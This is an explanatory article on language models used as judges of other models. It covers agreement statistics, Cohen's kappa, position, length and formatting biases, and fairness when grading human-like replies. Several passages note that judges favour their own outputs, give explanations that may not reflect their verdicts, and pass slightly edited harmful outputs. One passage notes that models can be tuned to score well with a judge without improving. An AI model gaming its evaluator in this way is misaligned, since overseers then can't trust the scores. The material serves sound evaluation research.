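# Language models as judges of other models, and their fairness when the thing judged is human-like behaviour

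## How one language model grades another

A language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text how to continue or answer the text it receives. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. A model judge is a language model prompted to grade, compare or label text, most often text from another language model. Researchers also call this method "LLM-as-a-judge", where LLM stands for "large language model". They use it to rank chatbots, filter training data and supply the reward signal when they train new models. They also use it in studies of conversation to judge how closely a chatbot resembles a person.

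Using one language model to grade another became popular because older grading methods fail on ordinary conversation. For example, someone in Denver, a mile above sea level, might tell a chatbot that their pasta is taking forever and ask at what temperature water boils there. The chatbot might reply, "About 95 °C, so yeah, give it a few more minutes. Same thing happens whenever I visit my sister up there."

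A program can mark a multiple-choice exam by comparing letters, but the pasta reply has no letter to compare. If the reference answer is "Water boils at about 95 °C in Denver", the reply fails an exact-match test. Softer measures such as BLEU, built for translation, and ROUGE, built for summaries, count how many words and short phrases an output shares with the reference. The simplest form of ROUGE is the share of the reference's words that appear in the output. The pasta reply gets two out of seven (counting "95 °C" as one word), while the false sentence "Water boils at about 100 °C in Denver" gets six out of seven. ROUGE does only a little better on real data. *G-EVAL* (Liu, Iter and colleagues, 2023) reports rank correlations of 0.165 to 0.205 between three versions of ROUGE and people's ratings of news summaries, where 1 would mean the same ordering and 0 no relation.

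Human raters can easily judge the pasta reply, but they are expensive. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) paid raters $20 for every 20 questions in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, the paper that named the method. Comparing every pair of n models takes n(n−1)/2 comparisons per question, so six models and 80 questions require 1,200 comparisons, or about $1,200 for a single vote on each. Twenty models would require 15,200. Specialist work takes longer to judge, and experts needed over an hour on average for one comparison in OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025), a test built from professional tasks. Wolfe estimates in *Using LLMs for Evaluation* that a full run of AlpacaEval, an automatic test of 805 instructions, takes under three minutes and costs under $10, while human annotation might take weeks. That makes automatic grading attractive to teams that want a new comparison after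 every change to their model.

### What goes into the prompt

*A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) represents the basic arrangement as ŷ = J(x, C), where J is the judge, x is the output being judged, C is whatever else the researcher puts in the prompt (instructions, criteria, perhaps a reference answer), and ŷ is the verdict. The formats differ in what x and C contain and in the kind of verdict the researcher asks for.

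In pairwise judging, the judge receives two outputs and picks the better one or declares a tie. Let the pasta reply be A, and let B be: "Water boils at approximately 95 °C in Denver due to reduced atmospheric pressure. Increase your cooking time by several minutes." A workable judge prompt could run:

> Below are a message and two replies, A and B. Decide which reply better serves the person who wrote the message. Put accuracy first and usefulness to someone in the middle of cooking second. Ignore the order and length of the replies. Give your reasons in two sentences, then end with a line containing only A, B or TIE.

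The last line has a fixed format so that an ordinary program can collect thousands of verdicts. The reasons come first because a model writes text from left to right, so an explanation written after the verdict cannot affect it.

In single-output scoring, the judge sees only reply A and gives it a label or a score, say from 1 to 10. This takes far fewer gradings at scale, for example 1,600 instead of 15,200 for twenty models and 80 questions. Zheng and colleagues note that single scores can miss small differences between outputs and are likely to shift more than pairwise verdicts when someone swaps in a different judge model.

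A rubric defines what each score means. For the pasta question, a reply might earn 5 points if it gives the temperature to within a degree and tells the cook what to do about it, 3 if it gets only the temperature right, and 1 if it gets the temperature wrong. Both replies earn a 5, and the sister doesn't affect either score.

The researcher can also put a reference answer into the prompt, which helps a great deal when the question has a definite answer. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 judge pairs of candidate answers to ten maths questions, showing each pair in both orders, for 20 judgments in all. GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 judgments with the plain prompt, in 6 when the prompt told it to solve the problem first, and in 3 when the prompt included a solution it had produced earlier without seeing the candidates. In one case, GPT-4 correctly calculated a bookshop bill of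 $280 when asked directly, but when the prompt contained a wrong answer of $295, it added 100, 90 and 90 and got 295.

### How GPT-4 became the default judge

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. Wolfe traces its first use as a judge to *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, a 155-page study published within ten days of the release, which covered the idea in less than a page. GPT-4 agreed with people only slightly more than half the time, though it had to pick a winner while they could call a tie.

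*Vicuna* (2023), a blog post published on 30 March by LMSYS, a research group centred on the University of California, Berkeley, announced a small open chatbot of the same name. The group had GPT-4 give each answer to 80 questions a score out of ten. Vicuna's total was 92% of ChatGPT's. The post's title claimed "90%* ChatGPT Quality", and the asterisk referred to a note that described the evaluation as "fun and non-scientific".

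To check this, Zheng and colleagues, many of them from the same team, wrote 80 two-turn questions, ten in each of eight categories such as writing, maths and roleplay, and called the set MT-bench. Six models answered them, from GPT-4 down to LLaMA-13B, a base model with no chat training. Fifty-eight people, mostly graduate students, cast about 3,000 votes on pairs of answers. A second set of 3,000 votes came from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors put their own question to two anonymous models and vote for the better reply.

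The paper defines agreement as the probability that two randomly chosen judges, one of each kind, give the same verdict on a randomly chosen question. These are the MT-bench figures for first-turn answers:

| | GPT-4 with people | People with each other | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ties left out | 85% | 81% | 50% |
| Ties included | 66% | 63% | 33% |

GPT-4 agreed with people on the Arena votes 87% of the time when ties were excluded and 64% when they were included. The top row of the table established the method's reputation, but it needs careful reading. Excluding ties and verdicts that flipped when the answers swapped places removed over a third of the votes in the GPT-4 comparison. Many of the remaining pairs were easy to judge, with agreement ranging from about 70% when the models were similar in strength to nearly 100% when one was much stronger.

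The comparison with agreement between people is also a little unfair to the people, as the paper's appendix explains. If three raters vote A, A and B, only one of the three pairs of raters agrees, but a judge that votes A agrees with two of the three raters. The paper therefore uses agreement between individual raters and the majority vote as the upper limit for any judge. That limit was 90% without ties and 81% with them, so GPT-4 came close where people had a clear preference and fell well short where they might not have had one. None of these percentages is corrected for agreement by chance, as a statistic called Cohen's kappa would be.

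Zheng and colleagues also named three biases:

- Position bias means favouring an output because of where it stands in the prompt. The authors had GPT-3.5 answer each question twice, so that the two answers were nearly equivalent, and swapped their order. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times in 65% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 46% and Claude-v1 in 24%. The prompt already told the judge to disregard order. Cutting that warning, together with the request for an explanation, lowered GPT-4's figure only to 62.5%.
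- Verbosity bias means favouring an output because it is longer. The authors padded 23 answers by restating every item of a list. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 preferred the padded version 91% of the time, GPT-4 9%.
- Self-enhancement bias, now more often called self-preference, means that a judge favours its own outputs beyond what their quality warrants. GPT-4's own answers won 10% more often under GPT-4 than under human raters, and Claude-v1's 25% more often under Claude-v1. The authors had too little data to say whether this was bias.

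Their remedy for the first was to run every comparison in both orders and count a win only if the same answer wins twice.

By 22 June 2023, LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8* (2023) had published GPT-4's MT-bench grades for each model beside the human votes.

G-Eval, the method of Liu and colleagues, took single-output scoring further in the same year. The researcher writes the task and one criterion, for instance the coherence of a summary on a scale of 1 to 5. The model first writes its own list of evaluation steps, then receives those steps with the text and fills in a score. Because models tend to return the same whole number again and again, G-Eval weights each possible score by the probability the model assigns to it:

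score = Σ p(sᵢ) × sᵢ

G-Eval averages the possible scores, weighted by the probability the model gives each one. If the model puts 0.1 on a 2, 0.6 on a 3 and 0.3 on a 4, the result is 3.2. GPT-4 did not expose its probabilities then, so G-Eval sampled 20 answers and used the frequencies. The method reached a rank correlation of 0.514 with human ratings of summaries, against 0.474 for the best earlier metric tested. Most of that performance seems to have come from GPT-4 itself, since simply asking it for a score from 1 to 5 already reached 0.479, while the full method with GPT-3.5 reached only 0.401.

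### Which models judge in 2026

Grading another model no longer requires GPT-4. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 general-purpose judges from nine providers in the spring, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2. Researchers in at least some fields still tend to choose OpenAI models. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) found that 36 of 49 studies used judges from the GPT family, and 27 of those used no other family.

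The largest recent gain in accuracy comes from letting the judge reason at length before it answers. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) tested judges on JudgeBench, a set of 350 answer pairs in which one answer is objectively right. GPT-5.6 picked the right answer 84.4% of the time without reasoning and 93.1% with it, while Claude Opus 5.5 reached 94.7% with reasoning. The study also tested decision models, a new and much cheaper kind of judge that returns a probability for each permitted verdict and writes no text. Fourteen of these scored between 66.6% and 84.6% on their own, and eleven of them passed 90% when given one reference answer per question from GPT-5.6. With a reference answer, picking the best of 16 answers cost about half a cent using Jev, one of the decision models, compared with eight cents using GPT-5.6 with reasoning.

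Some teams use agents as judges. These can run code, open files or look up a source before giving a verdict, which You and colleagues consider necessary when the evidence isn't in the text. Others pool the votes of many models, but this helps less than one would hope because models tend to make the same mistakes. Li, Yu and Li (2026) found in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* that a panel of 32 judges carried about as much information as two independent votes on three language-inference tasks.

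### Bias, fairness and the missing answer key

Judge bias is a systematic shift in verdicts caused by something other than the quality being measured. A fair judge gives equal scores to outputs that are equal in that quality, whether a person or a model wrote them.

A harsh judge can still be fair in this sense. *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (2026) compared seven model graders with teaching assistants on student projects marked out of 100. Claude Opus 5.5's marks had the highest correlation with the assistants' marks, 0.74, but were 41 points lower on average. Some of that gap may be legitimate, because the models worked from a slightly different rubric and without a report on whether the code ran. A judge that took 41 points off every student would still rank them correctly, but one that did so only to students who write short sentences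 would not, unless the course was grading sentence length.

Testing whether a judge is fair requires knowing independently which outputs are equal in quality. This is often possible for correctness. Both pasta replies give 95 °C, which a thermometer can check, so a judge that marks only one of them down for accuracy has clearly made an error. Judges do well on factual criteria. In *MKA* (2026), a test of professional tasks with factual pass-or-fail criteria, an automatic grader matched human raters on 96.2% of criteria, and the humans matched each other on 99.8%. Agreement was lower in *GDPval*, which asked which piece of work was better overall. Experts agreed with each other 71% of the time, and the automatic grader agreed with them 66% of the time.

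A researcher could change one line of the judge prompt to ask which reply is more human-like. Reply A includes "so yeah" and mentions a sister. Reply B reads like a leaflet, but many people write that way, particularly to strangers, and a person might have written it word for word. A reference answer doesn't help, because people would answer the pasta question in many different ways and any one answer is only a sample. The sister makes the judgement harder, because the same words would be a plain fact from a person and an invention from a chatbot. Whether mentioning her should raise the score depends on which of several senses of "human-like" the researcher has in mind.

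The judge is also a language model itself, so it may not be neutral when comparing machines with people. This matters less for factual questions such as boiling points, where its habits of style have little to do with the answer. But when it judges human-likeness, its idea of a natural reply comes from the same kind of training that produced the chatbot's reply. Liu and colleagues found a possible case of this in summaries. On average, GPT-4 scored summaries by GPT-3.5 above those by professional writers, even in the group where human raters had preferred the writers' work. Those raters barely agreed with one another, so their preferences are weak evidence of which summaries were better. But one of the two explanations the paper offers is that a model may apply the same idea of a good summary when it grades as when it writes. Such a judge would use the machine's habits as the standard.

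## How agreement, reliability and validity differ

Researchers usually defend a model judge with a single number, its raw agreement, which is the share of items on which its verdict matched a person's. Zheng and colleagues reported a raw agreement of 85% for GPT-4, excluding ties. Some of any such agreement is due to chance, and the figure also depends on which items the researchers counted.

### Agreement beyond chance

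Suppose a person and a model judge both label the same 100 chatbot replies as pass or fail. If both flip coins, they will still agree on about 50. Chrome for Developers' *Build an expert judge*, a Google guide for programmers, calls this the "luck floor". The floor rises when one label is more common than the other. If each rater passes 80 of the 100 replies at random, they will agree on about 68, because 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68.

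Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, subtracts the floor and rescales what is left:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each label. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement no better than chance, and negative for agreement worse than chance. If the two raters who each pass 80 of the 100 replies agree on 84, kappa is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5. If they had each passed 50, the same 84% agreement would give a kappa of 0.68.

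The correction matters most for lenient judges. If 95 of the 100 replies are acceptable, a judge that passes every reply agrees with a careful person 95% of the time, but it misses all five bad replies and its kappa is 0.

### A judge that always picks the first answer

Test-retest reliability is a judge's agreement with itself when rerun on the same items. Validity is how well its verdicts measure the quality they are supposed to measure. Drawing on the social sciences, Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) explain in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* that random errors, which change from one run to the next, reduce reliability, while systematic errors reduce validity.

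A pairwise judge that always picks the first answer has perfect test-retest reliability. If the better answer comes first half the time, the judge is right half the time and its kappa is 0. It has no validity, because it would give the same verdicts if both answers were blank.

RewardBench is a set of 2,981 answer pairs, each with one answer marked as preferable. Its standard loading script for this kind of test puts every preferred answer first, so a judge that always picks the first answer would score 100%. Norman and colleagues shuffled the positions before they used the set.

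Some judges give consistent results on repeated runs but are swayed by the order of the answers. Qwen 3 8B, a small open model, had the highest test-retest reliability on MT-bench (0.992) of the seventeen judges that Norman and colleagues ran repeatedly. But it changed its verdict on 37% of JudgeBench pairs when the two answers swapped places.

Single-output scoring has the same problem. Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, had two small open models, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, score 300 answers from 0 to 100, three times each. LLaMA gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of the answers, and Qwen for 92.3%. But their scores correlated with the average of nine human raters at only 0.275 and 0.340, and LLaMA's scores were 23 points too high on average. The human raters correlated with each other at 0.967, so disagreement among them can't explain the low correlations.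 Both models are weak judges by 2026 standards, but repeating the scoring would not have revealed this.

### Twenty-one judges on three benchmarks

Norman and colleagues did the largest test of this kind in March and April 2026, with 118 runs and about 541,000 judgments. They compared their 21 judges with human votes on 2,391 pairs from MT-bench, with the correct answers on JudgeBench's 350 pairs, and with the preferred answers on RewardBench. They set the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, to 0, and switched off or limited the judges' built-in reasoning. Reasoning helped GPT-5.6 a lot in Subramanian's test, so these results probably understate what some of the models can do.

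The table gives kappa for seven of the judges, with their rank among the 21 in brackets. Position bias and test-retest reliability are for MT-bench.

| Judge | MT-bench | JudgeBench | RewardBench | Position bias | Test-retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.511 (1) | 0.841 (2) | 0.898 (1) | 0.038 | 0.977 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.489 (2) | 0.875 (1) | 0.879 (4) | 0.004 | 0.958 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.465 (5) | 0.283 (20) | 0.769 (17) | 0.057 | 0.954 |
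| GPT-5.4 | 0.457 (7) | 0.606 (9) | 0.879 (5) | 0.083 | 0.932 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.437 (14) | 0.578 (12) | 0.817 (13) | 0.125 | 0.988 |
| Minimax M2.7 | 0.430 (17) | 0.715 (5) | 0.834 (10) | 0.020 | 0.888 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.406 (18) | 0.289 (19) | 0.616 (21) | 0.192 | 0.992 |

The rankings do not carry over well from one benchmark to another. Eleven of the 21 judges moved by four places or more, and Llama 3.3 70B fell from 5th on MT-bench to 20th on JudgeBench. This is partly because MT-bench hardly separates the judges. Their kappas range from 0.376 to 0.511 on MT-bench, compared with 0.271 to 0.875 on JudgeBench, so a tiny difference on MT-bench can move a judge several places. The benchmarks also measure different things. MT-bench records which answer people preferred, and a judge can predict that fairly well without being able to tell which of two proofs is correct.

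Position bias here means how far the first answer's share of wins is from 50% when the judge sees every pair in both orders. Each answer comes first once, so a judge with no position bias scores 0. Qwen's 0.192 means one position won about 69% of the time. A judge with a low score can still change many verdicts when the order changes, because shifts toward the first answer and shifts toward the second cancel out. GPT-5.4-mini scored only 0.013, yet it changed its verdict on 13.7% of MT-bench pairs when the order changed.

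Verbosity bias, measured as the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict, was below 0.011 for every judge. The authors warn that this result comes from one pairwise prompt and one measure of length, and they don't claim that the bias has disappeared.

### Where Gemini's missing points went

The paper's main finding is "kappa deflation", meaning that a judge's kappa is much lower than its raw agreement. On MT-bench, the gap was 34 to 41 percentage points for every judge. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the smallest gap, with raw agreement of 0.849 and a kappa of 0.511.

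Correcting for chance can't produce a gap that large. With two equally common outcomes and no ties, chance agreement is 0.5, so raw agreement of 0.849 would give a kappa of (0.849 − 0.5) / 0.5, or about 0.70. Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to MT-bench having three labels (A, B and tie), which puts chance agreement at about one third. But lower chance agreement raises kappa, in this case to 0.77.

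Ties seem to account for the rest. The raw agreement covers only pairs on which the human label was not a tie, while kappa uses all three labels. Working backwards from a kappa of 0.511, with chance at one third, gives

pₒ = 1/3 + 0.511 × 2/3 ≈ 0.67

So Gemini agreed with people on about 67% of all pairs, including ties. Including ties accounts for about 17 points of the 34-point gap, and correcting for chance accounts for about 16. The split depends on how common each label was. If chance agreement were 40%, ties would account for 14 points and the chance correction for 20.

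RewardBench has no ties and two balanced outcomes after the shuffle, so it is a good check on this explanation. GPT-5.4's raw agreement there was 0.940, for which the formula predicts a kappa of 0.880. The reported kappa is 0.879. The formula fits JudgeBench less well. Every pair there has a right answer, but Gemini's gap was 12.3 points instead of the predicted 3.6. This could happen if the judges sometimes called a tie and the raw figure left those verdicts out, but the paper doesn't give enough detail to be sure.

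The headline therefore mixes two effects. A raw agreement of 85% on MT-bench does go with a kappa of about 0.5, and researchers who quote only the raw agreement give a flattering picture. But roughly half of the "deflation" comes from comparing a score on the clear cases with a score on all cases.

A kappa of 0.5 is also close to the level at which people agree with each other. With ties included, the agreement figures from the original MT-bench study convert to a kappa of about 0.44 between people and about 0.49 between GPT-4 and people. The samples of votes differ somewhat, but the best judge of 2026 seems to be only slightly ahead of GPT-4 on this benchmark, and both do about as well as a second person would. A judge has little room to improve when the people it is predicting disagree this often. On JudgeBench, which has correct answers, kappa rose from 0.309 for GPT-4o to 0.875 for Claude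 Opus 4.6.

### How to check a judge before using it

Norman and colleagues turn their results into a minimum protocol:

1. Report kappa, or a similar statistic called Krippendorff's alpha, next to raw agreement, and treat it as the main result.
2. Show every pair in both orders and report the position bias.
3. Run the judge at least three times at temperature 0, with caching off so that the provider can't return a stored answer.
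4. Test it on at least two benchmarks, one based on preferences and one based on correctness.
5. If test-retest reliability is above 0.95, confirm that position bias is below 0.10 before calling the judge reliable.

This procedure is cheap to run and would catch most of the failures described so far, but it could be stricter in places. Step 2 should also include the share of verdicts that change when the order changes, since GPT-5.4-mini would otherwise look almost perfect. The condition in step 5 seems unnecessary, because a large position bias is a fault in any judge, including one that rarely repeats its own verdicts. A researcher who wants to grade human-likeness would first need human labels for that quality, which none of the three benchmarks has.

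Google published similar advice in October 2026, according to *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026). The company recommends running a judge several times on the same output and measuring its agreement with experts using a statistic corrected for chance. Large differences between runs suggest that the rubric is too vague. Google also suggests running at least two different models to see where they diverge, and giving each criterion to a separate judge so that neat formatting doesn't raise the score for accuracy.

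Disagreement between two models is a useful warning, but their agreement is weaker evidence because models often make the same mistakes, as Li and colleagues found with their panel of 32. In *When LLM judges agree, should we believe them?*, Podkopaev (2026) proposes giving less weight to judges whose outputs are highly correlated. A panel's judgements still need to be compared with people's, because an error shared by every member would not show up as disagreement.

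### Human-written and model-written items

A judge that works on one task may fail on another. Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, tested this with JUDGE-BENCH, 20 datasets with over 70,000 items that people had already rated. They gave eleven models of the GPT-4o generation the same instructions as the human raters, where those instructions were still available. They measured agreement between the models and the human raters with kappa for labels and a rank correlation for graded ratings.

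GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B had the highest average kappa, at 0.28, but scores varied widely between datasets. GPT-4o's kappa was 0.84 on a set about following instructions and −0.24 on a set of safety ratings. People also disagreed with each other about safety, and a single rater's kappa with the pooled human ratings was 0.27 on that set. On recipes, GPT-4o's correlation with the pooled ratings was 0.78, compared with 0.65 for a single person.

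Conversation was harder to judge. On graded ratings from the Persona Chat and Topical Chat dialogue sets, GPT-4o reached correlations of 0.22 and 0.26, compared with 0.61 and 0.56 for a single human rater. All the models did badly at predicting how engaging people found a text. Asking them to reason step by step did not consistently help, though current models reason far better than these did.

Every model agreed more closely with people when rating human-written items than when rating model-written ones, for both labels and graded ratings. This is the most important result for judging human-like behaviour, and Bavaresco and colleagues read it as a sign that the judges are biased towards machine output.

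Other explanations also fit the data. The two groups of items came from different tasks. Human-written text mostly had ratings for qualities such as grammar or toxicity, while model-written text had ratings for how well a system had translated, planned or replied, which may be harder to judge. A judge that was too harsh on model-written text could also produce the same gap in agreement as one that was too generous. Separating these explanations would require people and models to write for the same task, and human raters who didn't know which texts were model-written.

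A researcher who checks a judge only on human conversations may overestimate how well it will judge chatbot conversations. Studies of human-likeness usually include both kinds of text in one comparison, so researchers need to check the judge on each kind separately.

### Four assumptions, and the best replies

Chehbouni and colleagues argue that researchers adopted model judges before they had good evidence that the scores were valid. They question four assumptions behind the practice. Much of their evidence comes from judges that newer models outperform, but several of their arguments don't depend on which model is the judge.

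Researchers usually support the claim that model judges can stand in for people by showing that a judge's scores correlate with human ratings. This correlation supports the claim only if the ratings measure something well defined. In SummEval, for example, a widely used set of rated news summaries, human raters compared five summaries at a time and scored fluency from 1 to 5. Later studies had model judges score one summary at a time or compare two, on scales as different as 1–3 and 1–100, and one of those studies gave no definition of fluency.

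The best reply is that poor human labels are a reason to collect better ones. Where the criteria are clear, people agree and good judges agree with them, as on the factual criteria in *MKA*. A few good labels can also help a lot. *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, from AICET, a centre at the National University of Singapore, describes a method that estimates how often each judge accepts good outputs and rejects bad ones, then corrects for both. With five human-labelled datasets, its largest error was 1.2%, about half that of the best panel of 14 models. The reply is weaker for human-likeness, because people dispute the definition itself.

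Several findings cast doubt on whether language models are capable enough to judge. Chehbouni and colleagues cite evidence that judges replace the definitions in the prompt with their own, mix up criteria such as fluency and relevance, and give plausible explanations that may not reflect how they reached the verdict. *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (2025) reports that many widely used judges gave overall verdicts that did not follow from their own scores on the individual criteria. In one study of safety judges, small changes to harmful outputs led a judge to pass up to 100% of them as harmless.

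The reply is strongest on capability, because judges have improved so much on questions with right answers. Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Reliability Harness*, a testing tool from the research organisation RAND, also point to studies in which judges came close to human-level agreement on open-ended text. But judges are still weak at following instructions. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues, in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, asked Claude Haiku 5.5 to judge a response that encouraged a parent to give melatonin to a ten-year-old. The model found a violation when a rule against regulated advice was the only one it was given, but not when the same rule was part of a long set. Every model they tested became less consistent as the set grew, nearly always by becoming more lenient. Training the judge and writing clearer rules both helped.

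Language models can judge at scale, but the same models, or closely related ones, now write training data, grade it and evaluate the result. A judge may have seen the benchmark during training, or may favour a model trained on the judge's own outputs. Developers can also tune a model to score well with the judge without making the model better.

Scale seems manageable when people keep checking the judge. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Russell, 2026) describes 21 automatic judges at MagicSchool, a company whose AI tools for schools handle millions of messages a month. At first, only 0.6% of the problems the judges flagged were real. The company softened the rubrics, chose a model for each judge separately, and required several runs to agree before raising a flag. After these changes, 49% of the flagged problems were real, and the judges still caught every case in a synthetic set of extreme failures.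 Real failures may be harder to spot than synthetic ones, and the paper's results don't address the risk of a model training on its own judge's verdicts.

Chehbouni and colleagues mostly accept that language-model judges save money, but they object that the price leaves out lost income for the people who used to do the rating, energy and water use, and social biases that could spread through automatic grading. They count such consequences as part of validity. One can take them seriously and still reply that they affect whether to use a judge, not how accurate its scores are. Chehbouni and colleagues also point out that a model can spare human raters from reading violent or abusive material.

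### Does the verdict change when it should?

Most tests of judge bias change something irrelevant, such as the order of the answers, and check that the verdict stays the same. A judge that always picks the first answer fails when the order changes but passes all the tests that keep the order fixed, and a judge that scores one output at a time and gives everything a 7 passes every test.

*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures two things. Invariance, S, is the probability that a verdict stays the same after an edit that shouldn't matter. Sensitivity, R, is the probability that it changes after an edit that should. If a judge is grading the accuracy of the pasta reply, moving the sister to the start of the message shouldn't change the verdict, but changing 95 °C to 100 °C should. The judge that gives everything a 7 has S = 1 and R = 0, while a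 judge that changes its verdict after every edit has S = 0 and R = 1. The paper proves that neither number limits the other, so R can't be inferred from a high S.

They tested seven judges on whether a scientific claim goes further than its evidence. For the claim "This drug may lower blood pressure in men over 60", an edit to scope could change "men over 60" to "adults", and an edit to strength could delete "may". One family of models wrote the edits, a second checked them and a third judged the claims. Three people then decided independently whether each edit made the claim go further. The final set had 246 edits that should change the verdict and 96 that should not.

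At a setting that kept S at 0.90 or above, the judges averaged S = 0.945 and R = 0.319, missing about two thirds of the changes that mattered. They caught 44.5% of the edits that strengthened a quantifier, such as changing "some" to "all", but only 21% of those that removed a hedge such as "may". All seven judges noticed changes in scope better than changes in strength.

The comparison with people may be a little harsh, because the human annotators saw both versions side by side, which makes a missing "may" much easier to spot, whereas S and R are defined by verdicts on each version separately. The result also covers only one quality, and S excludes padding because the annotators couldn't agree on whether the padded sentences still made the same claim. Still, removing a hedge is a common way to overstate a finding, so a judge that usually misses it is a poor check on overstatement, even if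 its verdicts are stable.

Chen and colleagues also question the human labels that Norman and colleagues relied on. A simple predictor that saw only the surface form of the two answers reproduced 67.4% of the human votes in MT-bench. The voters may still have been right, since a longer or better organised answer is often a better one. But a judge can reach much of its agreement with people by responding to appearance alone. The near-zero length correlations in the 21-judge study are therefore somewhat puzzling, because judges that match people this often would normally pick up some of the same pattern.

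## Order, length, formatting and language

Norman and colleagues found near-zero length correlations in answers as the models wrote them. Longer answers usually differ from shorter ones in other ways too. They may include more information, or they may come from a weaker model that rambles. To isolate the effect of length, researchers change the length of a single answer and check whether the verdict changes. They test order, formatting and language in the same way.

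### Changing one thing at a time

*Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) writes the invariance expected of an unbiased judge as a formula:

E[s(T(x))] = E[s(x)]

Here x is the judge's input, T is an edit that doesn't change the facts or logic, s is the judge's score, and E is the average over many cases. It is hard to find an edit that changes only one thing.

The effect of order is easier to test than the effect of length, since two answers can be swapped without changing their wording. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Justice or Prejudice?*, had GPT-4o lengthen answers without going beyond the scope of the original. In their example, the edit added "ya know?" and "So yeah" to a terse calculation, making it much more casual as well as longer. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, padded answers with one fixed, harmless string of text. This avoids the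 change of tone, but a judge can probably spot such filler more easily than ordinary wordiness.

To test the effect of formatting, researchers usually have a model restyle plain prose in markdown, the markup that chatbots use for headings, bold type and bullet points, and compare the two versions. *VoirDire* (2026) warns that one reused set of GPT-4 rewrites, which adds emojis and headings, can also rephrase or expand the answer. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) uses a safer design for maths. A model formats a wrong solution like a textbook page, with instructions to leave the errors in, and the judge compares it with a plain correct one, so preferring the formatted solution is always a mistake.

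Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, also had Gemini 2.5 Pro judge each rewritten pair again, and dropped the pair if the verdict no longer matched the original human preference. This removes faulty rewrites, but it also removes pairs whose new formatting biased Gemini's verdict, so the remaining test is probably too easy.

### The early judges

Koo, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators*, gave 16 models pairs of answers in both orders. Their benchmark, CoBBLEr, measures how often a judge picks the first answer both times, or the last answer both times. A judge choosing at random would do each about 25% of the time. GPT-4 chose the first answer both times in 17% of pairs and the last in 6%. ChatGPT's figures were 38% and 3%. Some small models chose almost entirely by position. Baize, with 7 billion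 parameters, chose the last answer both times in 95% of pairs. Human raters showed an order effect in at most 20% of pairs.

Koo and colleagues also found that GPT-4 preferred the longer answer 56% of the time, ChatGPT 63% and people 52%. They left the answers at their original lengths, so part of that preference may be because the longer answers were better.

Ye and colleagues tested six judges for twelve biases and reported how many verdicts stayed the same after each edit. When the order of the answers was swapped, ChatGPT kept 56.6% of its verdicts and Claude 3.5 kept 83.2%. They also reran the judges with nothing changed. GPT-4 Turbo kept 85.6% of its verdicts on this rerun and 81.8% after the swap, so order explains only about 4 points of its instability. For ChatGPT the gap was 34 points. Padding changed between 2% and 12% of verdicts, but the padding test used factual questions on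 which one answer was clearly better, so a small bias would rarely have changed the verdict.

### What the 2026 tests found

Stronger judges are less affected by order and padding. Yang and colleagues used LLMBar, a set of 419 pairs in which the worse answer has some superficial appeal. Swapping the order changed 32% of verdicts by Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, and 12% to 15% of those by four releases of MiniMax M2. The padding effect was 55% for Qwen3-1.7B and about 13% for the MiniMax models.

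Formatting has the largest effect in recent tests. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) used pairs of answers that deserved a tie: two identical answers, an answer and a padded copy, or the same content in markdown and in prose. The bias score is the share of pairs in which the judge chose one kind of answer minus the share in which it chose the other. A score of 0 means no preference, and 1 means the judge always chose the first kind.

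| Judge | Preference for markdown | Preference for the longer answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 |

Position bias was at most 0.04 for all five judges. This figure may understate the bias, because a judge that is shown two identical answers can detect that they match. The same judges were less consistent when the answers differed, as the order-swapping results below show.

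The length preferences differ in sign, but there were only 50 pairs. Claude's −0.12 means it chose the short answer six more times than the long one, which could be chance. Llama's +0.44 means it chose the long answer 22 more times, which is much harder to attribute to chance. Soumik also cut 25 thorough answers to about 40% of their length. All five judges preferred the complete version at least 88% of the time, so the judges that liked padding could still recognise completeness.

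The judges would be right to prefer markdown if it is easier to read. Soumik had two people compare 30 of the formatting pairs, and they chose markdown 57% of the time on average. On the same pairs, GPT-4o chose it 53% of the time and the other four judges 73% to 97%. Two raters and 30 pairs are too few to establish what people in general prefer, but the gap between the raters and four of the five judges is wide.

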